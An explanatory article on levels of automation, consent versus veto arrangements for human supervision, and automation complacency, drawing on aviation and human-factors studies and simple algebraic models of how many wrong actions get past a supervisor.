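# Automation bias and human control when the computer acts unless a person objects

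## Who decides and who acts: the scale of levels of automation

Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. People who oversee automated systems are also prone to automation complacency, monitoring a system less than its possible failures require, usually after it has worked well. Because the machine has been doing the task, they can also end up out of the loop, no longer knowing what the system is doing or no longer able to do the task themselves.

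These failures matter most where a computer chooses an action and carries it out itself, either once a person agrees or unless a person objects in time. Aircraft and industrial plants have run partly in this way for decades, and AI agents have more recently begun to do so too. These agents are language-model systems that use software tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands or deleting files. In each case, a person is expected to catch the computer's mistakes, and the chance of catching them depends first on how the designers divided the work between person and computer.

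### Supervisory control

Engineers call the person's side of this division supervisory control. The supervisor sets goals, hands the work to a computer, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe supervisors as watching the computer controllers that act on the process, and agreeing or disagreeing with what those controllers do, rather than acting on it themselves. After an error, supervisors must take direct control, correct the problem and go back to watching. They may also choose a plan for dealing with a failure, give the system a new goal, or decide from moment to moment which tasks to take back. On a normal day, though, there is little of this to do. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation had been creating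 more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Much of the early thinking about levels of automation came from undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth. Operators at the surface had to cope with murky pictures, clumsy arms and delayed signals, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-of-a-kind jobs alone. The practical course was to give the arm a modest computer and leave the planning to a person.

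In a system then under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, the operator guided the arm to a nut on a bolt and recorded a short program: grip, make a half turn, pull, and turn again if the nut still resists with more than a set force. Pressing one button then ran the sequence on any nut, whichever way it faced. The operator could take over at any point by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

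### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation at a time when the popular notion was that a system was either automated or not. Each level describes how the computer and the person divide the work of choosing and carrying out an action. Their table ran to three pages, and most later writers use a condensed version that goes back to *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below follows that version.

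| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person takes all decisions and actions |
| 2–4 | Offers a complete set of options (2), narrows them to a few (3), or suggests one (4) |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a restricted time to veto, then acts automatically |
| 7 | Acts automatically, then necessarily informs the person |
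| 8 | Acts automatically and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts automatically and informs the person only if it, the computer, decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the person |

Suppose a woman has to be in Los Angeles on Monday and uses a travel program. At level 1, she searches the airlines herself. At level 2, the program lists every flight, at level 3 it lists a few that fit her calendar, and at level 4 it suggests one, which she can book or ignore. At level 5, the program fills in the form and buys the ticket if she presses "approve". At level 6, it tells her it will buy the ticket at six o'clock unless she cancels. At level 7, it buys the ticket and then sends her the receipt. At level 8, she finds out about the purchase only if she looks. At level 9, the program tells her only if it rates the purchase as worth mentioning, and at level 10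 it books and rebooks flights, ignoring her.

Level 5 is a consent arrangement and level 6 is a veto arrangement, so if she does nothing, the computer buys the ticket only at level 6. The veto window is the time between the message and six o'clock. Level 6 is the highest level at which she is guaranteed a chance to prevent the purchase. From level 7 upwards, she can at best undo it.

### What changed between 1978 and 2000

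The condensed table differs from the original in more than length. Kaber and Endsley explain that Sheridan and Verplank built their levels by assigning five verbs ("gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells") to either the person or the computer. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reports that at the lowest levels of the 1978 scale, a person did everything until the computer took over to execute the decision. At level 1 of the 2000 version, the computer gives no assistance at all. The older starting point makes sense for seabed work, where somebody on a ship cannot turn a nut without a machine. Level 4 also changed slightly. In the paraphrase of the 1978 scale presented at GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, the computer "selects an action" and the person chooses whether to perform it. In the 2000 version, the computer only suggests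 one.

The comparison is less certain for level 6. Writers often attribute to the 1978 report a wording in which the computer informs the person "in plenty of time" to stop the action, but that phrase circulates mainly at second hand and should be treated as unconfirmed. If it is genuine, level 6 originally guaranteed the person enough time to stop the action, whereas the later wording only sets a time limit, which could be a day or four seconds. The later wording is not in doubt, and Sheridan kept it in his own table in *Automation as alien* (2014), an essay for air traffic controllers and pilots, where the computer again allows "a restricted time for human veto". That table has only nine levels because he dropped the one at which the computer decides whether to inform anybody, but levels 5 and 6 keep their numbers.

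Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), adds a level 6.5, arguing that a level important in both theory and practice was missing between 6 and 7. At level 6, the computer announces an action and waits, so a person has time to veto it. At level 6.5, it announces the action as it performs it, leaving no time for a veto. At level 7, it acts and then reports.

### Four stages instead of one

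The larger change in 2000 was to add a second dimension, the stage of work being automated. The ten levels came from a question about choosing an action and carrying it out, as Inagaki notes, and had little to do with the work that comes before. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has a level for each stage instead of a single number.

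In air traffic control, for example, Sheridan describes the pressure to let automation watch the traffic, spot a possible collision and alert the controller, who then turns to the screen and decides on a remedy. Such a system has a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information and a low level for choosing and acting. The arm with the nut had the opposite profile, since the operator found the nut and decided what to do with it, and the machine turned it.

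Chris Miller, an engineer who designed interfaces for delegating work to unmanned aircraft, argues in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (2005) that even the four stages are rough bundles of many specific tasks, each of which can be given its own level of authority. In his example of a flight to photograph a target, the aircraft would have no single level of automation, because the automation might need approval to take off, have full authority to fly to the target, and only recommend how to take the picture.

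Rival scales also use the same numbers for different arrangements, so a level number is ambiguous without the name of its scale. Endsley and Kaber drew up ten levels by dividing four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one, implementing it) between person and computer. At their level 5, "decision support", the person and the computer both generate options, the person selects one and the computer carries it out. At level 5 on the scale of 1978 and 2000, the person approves a choice the computer has already made.

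### Why designers choose the upper levels

Sheridan, in *Automation*, describes the general appeal of automation as everything machines do for people faster, more accurately and more efficiently than people could do directly. Levels 2 to 4 already provide some of these benefits, so the case for higher levels has to rest on the drawbacks of waiting for a person.

One reason to let the computer act is speed. A controller who receives an alert must drop some other task, look, understand the situation, decide, and then reach the aircraft by radio. Sheridan thinks that when a person would have to perform a function within a well-defined window of time, automation should take control, if only to give the person time to recover. He also doubts whether designers can define such situations well, and asks how long the automation should wait before taking control.

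Volume and workload matter more often than the need for a split-second response. Every approval takes attention, and in the settings Kaber and Endsley had in mind, such as piloting and advanced manufacturing, several tasks compete for it at once. A traveller can easily approve one ticket, but an office that books hundreds of trips a week will want the program to book them without waiting for approval. Miller says more generally that delegation saves no work if it hands over no authority. Kaber and Endsley say that a desire to cut costs, by reducing each operator's work and then the number of operators, had driven much design. They object that designers who work this way consider only what the computer can do under normal conditions, assign it all of that, and leave the operator with the rest.

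The operator may also be unavailable. Signals to the seabed arrive late or garbled, and people in offices sleep and go to meetings. If nobody answers, a system that needs consent stops, while one that acts unless vetoed continues. Continuing is an advantage when the system has to keep running, but it means the system can act without anyone having looked at the decision.

### Criticism of the scale

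The levels in the table differ in three ways. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer shows, levels 5 and 6 in what a person must do to permit or stop an action, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person learns afterwards. These can vary independently. A travel program that buys tickets without asking and then reports every fare it considered is at level 7. One that asks for approval each time but conceals the alternatives is at level 5, although its user may well understand less of what is going on.

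Miller has a different complaint. The scale, as he reads it, covers only the authority relationship between person and machine, and leaves out two other things people mean when they call a system highly automated. One is how abstract a task the machine can accept. An assistant needs to work out more for itself when told "Get me to LAX on Monday" than when given a list of instructions about airline, hotel and car. The other is how much the machine controls. An assistant who can make $5,000 decisions on the company's credit line has more autonomy than one who must get approval for anything over $100. A program can have level 6 authority over a train ticket or over the corporate jet, but a missed veto costs far more with the jet.

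Another criticism is that the scale doesn't help designers choose a level. Sheridan replies in his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that such guidance "was never intended in the original paper". He had already remarked in 2000 that readers took the published levels more seriously than expected. His defence works for the 1978 paper but is less convincing for the 2000 model, which he co-authored and which its abstract presents as "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated". Jamieson and Skraaning criticise this use in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They doubt that levels predict how people will perform, a dispute about experimental evidence, and so doubt that levels belong in design at all.

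Despite this, the scale is still used. Inagaki lists aviation, railways, cars and nuclear plants among the fields that use it, and PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, cites both the 1978 and the 2000 versions. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) used the ten levels to sort data-analysis programs in which person and software share the initiative. It found only five of the ten in use, and at the highest of these the system acts and then informs the person. One program in the review, which proposes to merge or split groups of documents, fits the scale badly. It gives the user limited time to accept or decline, which resembles level 6, but it acts when the user clicks an accept button, which belongs to level 5.

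The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to using a single scale. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020), he calls the ten levels "mind-limiting", because on one dimension more automation always means less human control. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, and urges designers to aim high on both. He argues that this would make systems more reliable and safe. He did not measure this, but the separation is still useful.

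Two travel programs could both be at level 6. One might announce a purchase at three in the morning and allow ten minutes to object. The other might allow until the following evening, show the fares it rejected and buy a refundable ticket. They are identical on the old scale, but on Shneiderman's map they are equally automated and far apart in control. The map does need some account of what counts as high control, beyond the label itself.

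## Acting with consent and acting unless vetoed

If the supervisor doesn't respond, the computer acts under a veto arrangement but not under a consent arrangement. The two arrangements can otherwise be identical, with the same proposal, the same screen and the same power to refuse.

A supervisor who does not answer may have read the proposal and found nothing wrong with it, but may also be asleep, busy with another alarm, or still trying to understand the message. The computer usually cannot tell which. A system that requires consent treats silence as a refusal for the time being, while one that acts unless vetoed treats it as agreement.

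Buttons and labels can obscure whether a program needs consent or acts unless vetoed, so it helps to consider what it does if the supervisor doesn't respond. Suppose a travel program shows a large "approve" button beside a countdown, and buys the ticket when the countdown ends even if the traveller hasn't pressed the button. This is a veto arrangement, although the button makes it look like a request for consent. If the program instead drops the booking when the countdown ends unless the traveller has confirmed it, it needs her consent.

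### Names from the cockpit

Aviation researchers call the two arrangements management by consent and management by exception, and commonly trace the terms to Billings's *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), a technical memorandum from NASA's Ames Research Center. The second term makes more sense in business, where a manager leaves routine work to subordinates and deals only with departures from the plan. In a cockpit, the pilot is the manager, and the automation carries on until the pilot objects.

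Billings wanted "automation designed to work cooperatively with human operators in pursuit of stated objectives", a definition that the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) quotes in its chapter on automating air traffic control. The chapter argues for keeping people involved because no automation or designer can foresee everything that may happen in a complex environment, so human experience and judgement will be needed. A system can make use of that judgement by acting only with a person's consent, or by acting unless a person vetoes the action.

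Miller uses plainer names, "approval" and "override". With approval authority, a subordinate submits one or more plans and cannot proceed until the supervisor approves one. With override authority, the subordinate proceeds unless the supervisor steps in. He leaves open whether the subordinate is a machine, so the same terms would fit a person. His override is broader than level 6 because it does not require a veto window, though he says the supervisor and subordinate might agree on one.

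### How many wrong actions get through

Simple algebra shows when the choice between the two arrangements matters. Suppose a computer proposes N actions, of which a fraction e are wrong. The supervisor examines a fraction a of all proposals and recognises the error in a fraction c of the wrong ones examined. For simplicity, suppose also that the supervisor chooses which proposals to examine without knowing which are wrong, and never rejects a correct one.

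Under consent, a wrong action can get through in two ways. The supervisor may examine it and miss the error, which happens to a share a(1 − c) of the wrong proposals. Or the supervisor may approve it without looking. If r is the share of unexamined proposals that the supervisor approves anyway, this accounts for a further (1 − a)r. Adding the two gives:

Wrong actions under consent = eN[a(1 − c) + (1 − a)r]

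Under a veto, it is easier to count the wrong actions that the supervisor stops. The supervisor has to examine the proposal, recognise the error and object before the veto window closes. If a share t of objections arrives in time, the supervisor stops a share a × c × t of the wrong actions, and the computer carries out the rest:

Wrong actions under a veto = eN[1 − act]

The table below illustrates this with 1,000 proposals, of which 20 (2 per cent) are wrong. The supervisor examines half of the proposals and recognises 80 per cent of the errors in that half. These numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

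| Arrangement | Wrong actions carried out | Right actions left waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Consent; nobody approves unexamined proposals (r = 0) | 2 | 490 |
| Consent; the supervisor approves half of them (r = 0.5) | 7 | 245 |
| Consent; the supervisor approves all of them (r = 1) | 12 | 0 |
| Veto; every objection arrives in time (t = 1) | 12 | 0 |
| Veto; half the objections arrive in time (t = 0.5) | 16 | 0 |

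In the first row, consent works as intended. The supervisor examines 500 proposals, 10 of them wrong, and misses two of the errors. The computer doesn't act on the other 500 proposals, which blocks 10 wrong actions but also 490 right ones. Somebody will be waiting for those 490, and the quickest way to satisfy them is to approve the backlog without reading it.

Doing so is reflexive approval, and it raises the number of wrong actions from 2 to 12, the same as under a veto. The match does not depend on the numbers chosen. Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the extra wrong actions that a veto lets through:

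eN[(1 − a)(1 − r) + ac(1 − t)]

The first term counts the unexamined errors that consent holds back, and it is zero when r is 1. The second counts the errors that the supervisor recognises too late to stop, and it is zero when t is 1. Reflexive approval therefore makes consent work like a veto. In the example, it still prevents four more wrong actions than a real veto, because a supervisor who examines a request can take as long as needed, while some objections under a real veto come too late.

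So we can tell little about a system's safety from its approval requirement unless we know how people give that approval. Supervisors tend to check less when a machine has worked well, and users of AI agents also approve requests without reading them. A supervisor might move from the first row of the table to the third without any change to the software.

The model oversimplifies by using the same a and c for both arrangements, when in practice the arrangement may affect how closely people look. A request for consent brings somebody to the screen, but it also interrupts them, and people may look less closely at the hundredth request of the day than at a single message about something unusual. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

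### Cases that do not fit neatly

Some systems are hard to classify by what happens when the user does not respond. The simplest example is a system with a countdown too short to read. If a program announces a purchase and makes it two seconds later, the user has a cancel button but no real chance to use it. In the formula, t falls to zero and all 20 wrong actions go through, as they would without the announcement. "Notice" is a more accurate name for this than "veto". Weapons designers have faced the same problem, notably with the Patriot missile system.

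Deciding how long a countdown must be is harder, because people differ. Sheridan writes that some people take much longer than average to grasp a situation, decide correctly and act, especially under stress. A countdown that suits the average supervisor may therefore be too short for many others. He also warns that switching off the automation is less of a solution than it seems, because people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, sometimes much more than designers expect.

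Another difficult case arises when an operator approves a plan but not its steps. In Miller's example of the flight to photograph a target, a planning program works out the route and its waypoints. An operator who sees the whole route before approving it has consented to each waypoint. One who approves only the words "overfly target" has consented to the goal, and the program then chooses the waypoints without needing the operator's consent. If the program announces each waypoint and waits for an objection, the operator has consented to the plan and can veto its steps. Which arrangement applies depends on what the operator could know about each step when pressing the "approve" button.

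A person can also consent in advance to a whole class of actions by setting a standing rule. A traveller might tell the program to buy any ticket to Los Angeles under $300, perhaps months before it buys one, and from then on it makes each purchase unless she objects. If the program announces each purchase and waits, she has a veto. If it only sends receipts, she has neither consented to the individual ticket nor had a chance to veto it. The rule saves her work because she no longer examines the cases it covers, so it depends on how well she anticipated those cases when she wrote it. For example, a price limit will not stop the program from buying a cheap ticket for the wrong date.

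A car that sounds a warning as it brakes for a pedestrian is at Inagaki's level 6.5, because the notice comes as the action begins. Miller questions whether such notice has a purpose, and suggests that if the supervisor can't override an action, it might make sense to report it only when it is complete. But people can use a warning for more than objecting. A driver who knows why the car is braking can hold the wheel steady, and is less likely to mistake the braking for a fault and fight it.

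The difference between a veto and mere notice is less clear when an action takes a long time. In the programs Miller had built, the computer submitted its plan for approval either before or while carrying it out. If an AI agent announces that it is deleting 10,000 files and begins at once, a supervisor who objects after 10 seconds is too late to save the first few hundred but can still veto the rest. Stopping halfway can do harm, however. Miller notes that an intervention may itself make a system unstable, and half a software update can be worse than either none or all of it.

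Notifying a person after the computer has acted can still give them a veto if undoing the action is free and complete. A traveller who can cancel a ticket for a full refund until the next evening loses little if she learns of the purchase before then. Notice given after the computer has sent an email, paid a fraudster or launched a missile would not provide a veto, because the person could not undo the action.

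### Airline pilots' preferences

Airline pilots have worked with both arrangements for decades. In 2000, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter published a survey in which 206 airline pilots compared management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason.

But the pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. 78.2 per cent of them reported having been surprised by the automation, and substantial numbers said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both.

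An autopilot can be both too easy and too hard to override, because pilots can object to what it does in several ways. A pilot might disconnect it with an accidental push yet struggle to make it follow a different route. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports a study of pilots in computerised cockpits in which more than 75 per cent of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, and far fewer concerned taking manual control. Pilots evidently find it easier to object by stopping the automation than by giving it a new instruction, but in flight they often need to give a new instruction.

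A survey can show what pilots want and remember, but not whether requiring their consent gives them the control they want from it. Researchers can test that only by giving pilots wrong proposals and recording which ones they approve.

### Why consent breaks down

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions about altitude, speed and route. Every descent contained a different conflict, either in the clearance or in how the aircraft's automation carried it out. They varied the time pressure and the display design, and recorded whether pilots noticed the problem before letting the automation go ahead.

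Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, explain the two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong. It may be impossible, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft, or inappropriate because it clashes with a regulation or another constraint on the flight. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries it out in a way the pilot does not want.

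Changing the runway in the flight computer can produce a conflict of the second kind. Olson describes computers that delete all the altitude restrictions stored for the approach when the pilot changes the landing runway. This is sensible if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but if it is only moving to a parallel runway, the controller still expects the pilot to meet those restrictions. By approving the runway change, the pilot has also unknowingly approved the deletion.

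The pilots in the experiment often failed to detect the conflicts, so they did not stop what the machine proposed. They did worse under time pressure. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. The two problems reinforce each other. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments but check particular displays to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. These checks work when the automation fails to do something, because the expected change is missing from the display, but they can miss an extra action, which shows up on a display the pilot had no reason to check.

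Trust also played a part. In his doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, and also when they had low trust in the automation. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to check whether a clearance makes sense. The second result is more puzzling, but perhaps general suspicion of the automation does not help a pilot who cannot tell where to look.

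Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study that compared loading clearances straight into the flight computer with having pilots enter them. Pilots using the automatic system knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice that a clearance to "descend" gave an altitude above them. When the aircraft began to climb, they were slower to intervene, and some presumed the autopilot was faulty and tried to troubleshoot it, although it was following the clearance. Entering an altitude by hand is tedious, but it probably helps pilots catch such errors because they have to read the number.

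The dates and wording of these publications suggest that they draw on much the same experiment, so they should not count as separate confirmations. The 2001 study had no veto group, so it cannot show whether pilots would have done better or worse under management by exception. Every descent contained a conflict, far more than a pilot would meet on ordinary flights. This could have made the pilots more alert than usual, so detection might be worse in service.

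Even with these limits, the experiment shows that consent can fail when people do examine the requests, because c can be low even when a is high. Olson cites another simulator study in which nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. For those pilots c was a little over 0.75, close to the 0.8 assumed in the table. For an unexpected extra action it may be much lower. If a supervisor examined all 1,000 requests but recognised only 30 per cent of the errors, 14 wrong actions would get through, compared with 12 when the supervisor approved half the requests without reading them.

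Supervisors need a display that shows what the machine is about to do, including actions nobody requested. Training them to stop and look before they approve would not solve this problem on its own.

### Consent, veto and manual control compared

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) directly compared management by consent with management by exception in a simulated search for targets. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft, and each person worked in both of these modes and under manual control. The computer's advice was always correct for one group and correct 95 per cent of the time for the other. The researchers did not tell participants which kind they would get.

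Participants performed clearly better with consent than with manual control or management by exception. Consent presumably saved work compared with manual control, because the computer had already found an action and the person only had to accept or refuse it. It also gave the person a say before anything happened, compared with management by exception. Participants' ratings of workload, trust and awareness of the situation were less clear-cut and depended on the number of aircraft and the accuracy of the advice.

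This supports requiring consent, but only under conditions like those in the experiment. Four aircraft do not generate hundreds of requests a day, and a laboratory session is short, so the participants had little opportunity to start approving requests by reflex. Advice that is wrong one time in 20 also gives people a reason to keep checking. The experiment had too few participants to show where the advantage would end as the number of aircraft grew or errors became rarer. The algebra suggests that the advantage would shrink as approval became automatic, and the experiment with airline pilots suggests that it would be small for errors that are hard to see.

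### What research on defaults adds

Outside automation, psychologists and economists have studied what people do when inaction counts as a choice. In an online experiment on organ donation, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) found that 42 per cent of participants agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, while 82 per cent stayed donors when they had to opt out. When participants had to choose without a default, 79 per cent agreed. Johnson and Goldstein suggest that people keep a default partly because changing it takes effort and partly because they read it as a recommendation.

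Both reasons apply to a veto. A supervisor who sees that the computer is about to act may take this as a sign that the action is sound, and may let a doubtful case pass to avoid the trouble of objecting. This is left out of the formula for a veto, which applies only if supervisors object to every error they recognise. If the supervisor in the example objected to only three-quarters of them, they would stop 6 wrong actions instead of 8, even with unlimited time.

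The comparison works less well for consent, where the default is refusal. If supervisors simply stuck to defaults, requests would pile up unanswered. Supervisors who approve reflexively are instead departing from the default without thinking, because it blocks work they want done and one click lets that work proceed. Somebody who leaves the box empty on a donor form, by contrast, loses nothing that day.

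Most people also choose only once whether to donate their organs and can change their minds years later, whereas a supervisor may face hundreds of proposals and have only minutes to object to each. A decision about donation expresses a preference, so nobody else can mark it as wrong. A supervisor has to find errors, so an 82 per cent acceptance rate could be too high or too low, depending on how many proposals were bad. Research on defaults is good evidence that silence does not mean agreement, but it cannot supply values for the formula.

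### The case for a veto

So far the comparison has counted only wrong actions. This favours consent, because requiring consent can never let through more wrong actions than allowing a veto if supervisors are equally attentive under both. But delaying a correct action too long can also do harm.

In the example, consent without reflexive approval prevents 10 wrong actions that a veto with timely objections would let through, but it delays 490 right ones. If all wrong actions are equally bad and all delays are equally bad, consent is worth requiring only when a wrong action is more than 49 times as bad as a delay. An unnecessary wait for a train ticket might cause a few minutes' annoyance, while a wrong ticket might cost $200, so consent could easily be worth it. It would not be worth it for a program that files incoming emails into folders. The threshold also rises as the computer improves.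 If only 2 proposals in 1,000 were wrong, a wrong action would have to be more than 499 times as bad as a delay.

Requiring consent is a safe default only if the computer can wait for an answer without serious harm, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air to wait. An absent supervisor can do as much damage by failing to approve an emergency measure as by failing to object to a bad one. For example, some automated cars drive themselves and ask the driver to take over within a certain time when they reach their limits. If the driver is asleep, nobody is in charge of a car that needs permission to pull over. Instead, the car should slow down and stop unless the driver intervenes.

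The pilots in the survey recognised this when they moved towards management by exception under time pressure. But time pressure also made the pilots in the experiment worse at detecting conflicts. When a decision is urgent, there is more reason to let the computer proceed, but people are also less likely to catch its mistakes. Letting the computer act unless vetoed may still be the right choice in such a case, but only if the computer's decisions are good enough to justify it, because the supervisor can't be relied on to add much safety.

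As Miller's flight example implies, designers can require consent only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo and let the rest proceed. Suppose that such a rule selects 200 of the 1,000 proposals, and that these contain 15 of the 20 errors. A supervisor who examines all 200 and recognises 80 per cent of the errors stops 12 wrong actions. Eight get through, compared with 12 under a plain veto, and the supervisor examines 200 proposals instead of 500. The gain depends on how well the rule selects the proposals that contain errors. If it did no better than chance, the 200 would contain only about 4 of the errors, and about 17 wrong actions would get through.

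## Automation complacency: watching a reliable machine less

A supervisor can come to check a smaller share of a computer's proposals without anyone deciding that she should. Suppose a clerk oversees a program that books travel for an office. She reads every booking in the first week, one in ten by the third month and none by the end of the year, because every one she read was right. Definitions of automation complacency vary, but according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) they generally share three parts: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result.

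Each part of the definition excludes some cases. A driver who stops checking the mirrors of an ordinary car is careless, but has no automation to monitor. A clerk who skips bookings that nobody needs to read has not fallen below any standard. A clerk who skips bookings she should have read does not strictly count as complacent until a wrong ticket goes through. This last part is awkward because it makes complacency depend partly on luck. If two clerks read equally little, only the one whose program makes a mistake may count as complacent. Some experimenters therefore measure how much people check as well as the errors they miss.

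### Trust, boredom, fatigue and vigilance

Trust is an attitude towards a machine, whereas complacency is a behaviour. They often go together, and some researchers have found that people who trust automation more also monitor it less effectively. But however much a clerk trusts the travel program, she may skip bookings because the phone keeps ringing, or read them all because her employer insists. In 2026 USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, reported that aviators' ratings of their trust in automation did not predict how much they used it, but that the aviators complied with it more when their mental workload was high.

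Bored people usually have too little to do, but in experiments complacency appears mainly when people are overloaded.

Complacency depends on how reliable the machine has been, so even a well-rested supervisor can become complacent. Fatigue, by contrast, makes a supervisor worse at watching any machine, reliable or not, and eases after a night's sleep.

The longer people watch for rare and unpredictable signals, the worse they become at telling them from the background, even if no machine shares the job. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) treats this decline in vigilance separately from complacency, which it attributes to uncritical reliance on a system. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible, so some lapses would remain even in supervisors who never became complacent. Mind wandering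 seems to be a separate problem too, since *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) found that it did not depend on the automation's reliability.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Shorter shifts should help a supervisor who is tired or has watched for too long, but they will not change the mind of one who believes the machine does not need watching.

### The 1993 experiment

The first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

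The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. Participants whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, regardless of whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable.

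Judging by the single-task result, participants could see the failures and knew what to look for. Boredom doesn't explain the misses either, since watching a panel with nothing else to do is duller than watching it while flying. People missed failures when the automated task competed for attention with tasks they had to do themselves. If they neglect tracking, the error appears on the screen at once, but neglecting the automated task usually has no consequence and only occasionally means missing a malfunction.

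Some of the routines with constant reliability in the experiment were constantly unreliable, so the result does not simply show that people stop watching good machines. Participants have no new reason to change how they divide their attention when a routine keeps missing the same proportion of malfunctions, but they do when it gets worse after 10 minutes. Real automation is usually steady too, and it fails far less often than a laboratory routine, so supervisors rarely get a reminder to check it.

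### Experts and rare failures

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, concluded that both inexperienced and expert participants become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome it. For example, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers performed better with the aid when it was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they detected one particular conflict better without it.

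Practice may not help, because operators practising with a reliable machine mostly watch it succeed. According to the 2017 review, operators of a system that fails only once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. An operator may work a whole career without seeing one, and so have no way to tell from experience that the machine can fail.

People who do check also miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a target, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. This effect is not complacency, because the task involved no automation, but it affects the same supervisors. A more reliable machine may therefore reduce both the share of proposals that people examine (a in the earlier formulas)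 and the share of errors that they recognise in those proposals (c).

### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. A supervisor with several things to watch cannot look at all of them continuously, so even one who divides attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show that a supervisor watched too little, an experimenter needs to know how often the supervisor looked and how often they should have looked.

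They also objected on moral grounds that calling behaviour complacent means blaming the operator for failing to detect signals, a remark quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations. An investigator who uses the word as an explanation may not ask whether anyone could have kept up with all the displays.

According to sampling theory, a supervisor who wants to follow a fluctuating instrument fully must look at it at least twice as often as its fastest fluctuation. A dial that swings up to three times a minute therefore needs at least six looks a minute. But following every fluctuation may not be worth the effort. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, instead calculated how long to wait between looks to get the most value from them, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls at each look using the best information available.

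A simpler calculation shows how the optimum depends on the machine. Suppose that faults occur at random, on average once every M minutes, and that each costs h units for every minute until somebody notices it. Each look costs k units and reveals any fault. A supervisor who looks every T minutes pays k/T per minute for looking. A fault waits T/2 minutes on average for the next look, which adds hT/(2M) per minute. The total is smallest when:

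T = √(2kM/h)

If each check counts as 1 unit of loss, an unnoticed fault counts as 5 units a minute, and a fault occurs every 1,000 minutes on average, the best interval between checks is 20 minutes. If the machine becomes four times as reliable, the best interval doubles to 40 minutes.

If an experimenter records a miss whenever nobody reports a fault within 5 minutes, the supervisor who looks every 20 minutes will miss three-quarters of the faults, and the one who looks every 40 minutes will miss seven-eighths. Both are checking as often as they should, given their own trade-offs. A lower detection rate with a more reliable machine can therefore result from either complacency or a sensible division of effort. The supervisor still misses the faults in both cases, but the lower rate alone is not a reason to blame carelessness.

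Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applied their model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, as the complacency account would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when it should have become less efficient if good experience with the automation had been making them complacent.

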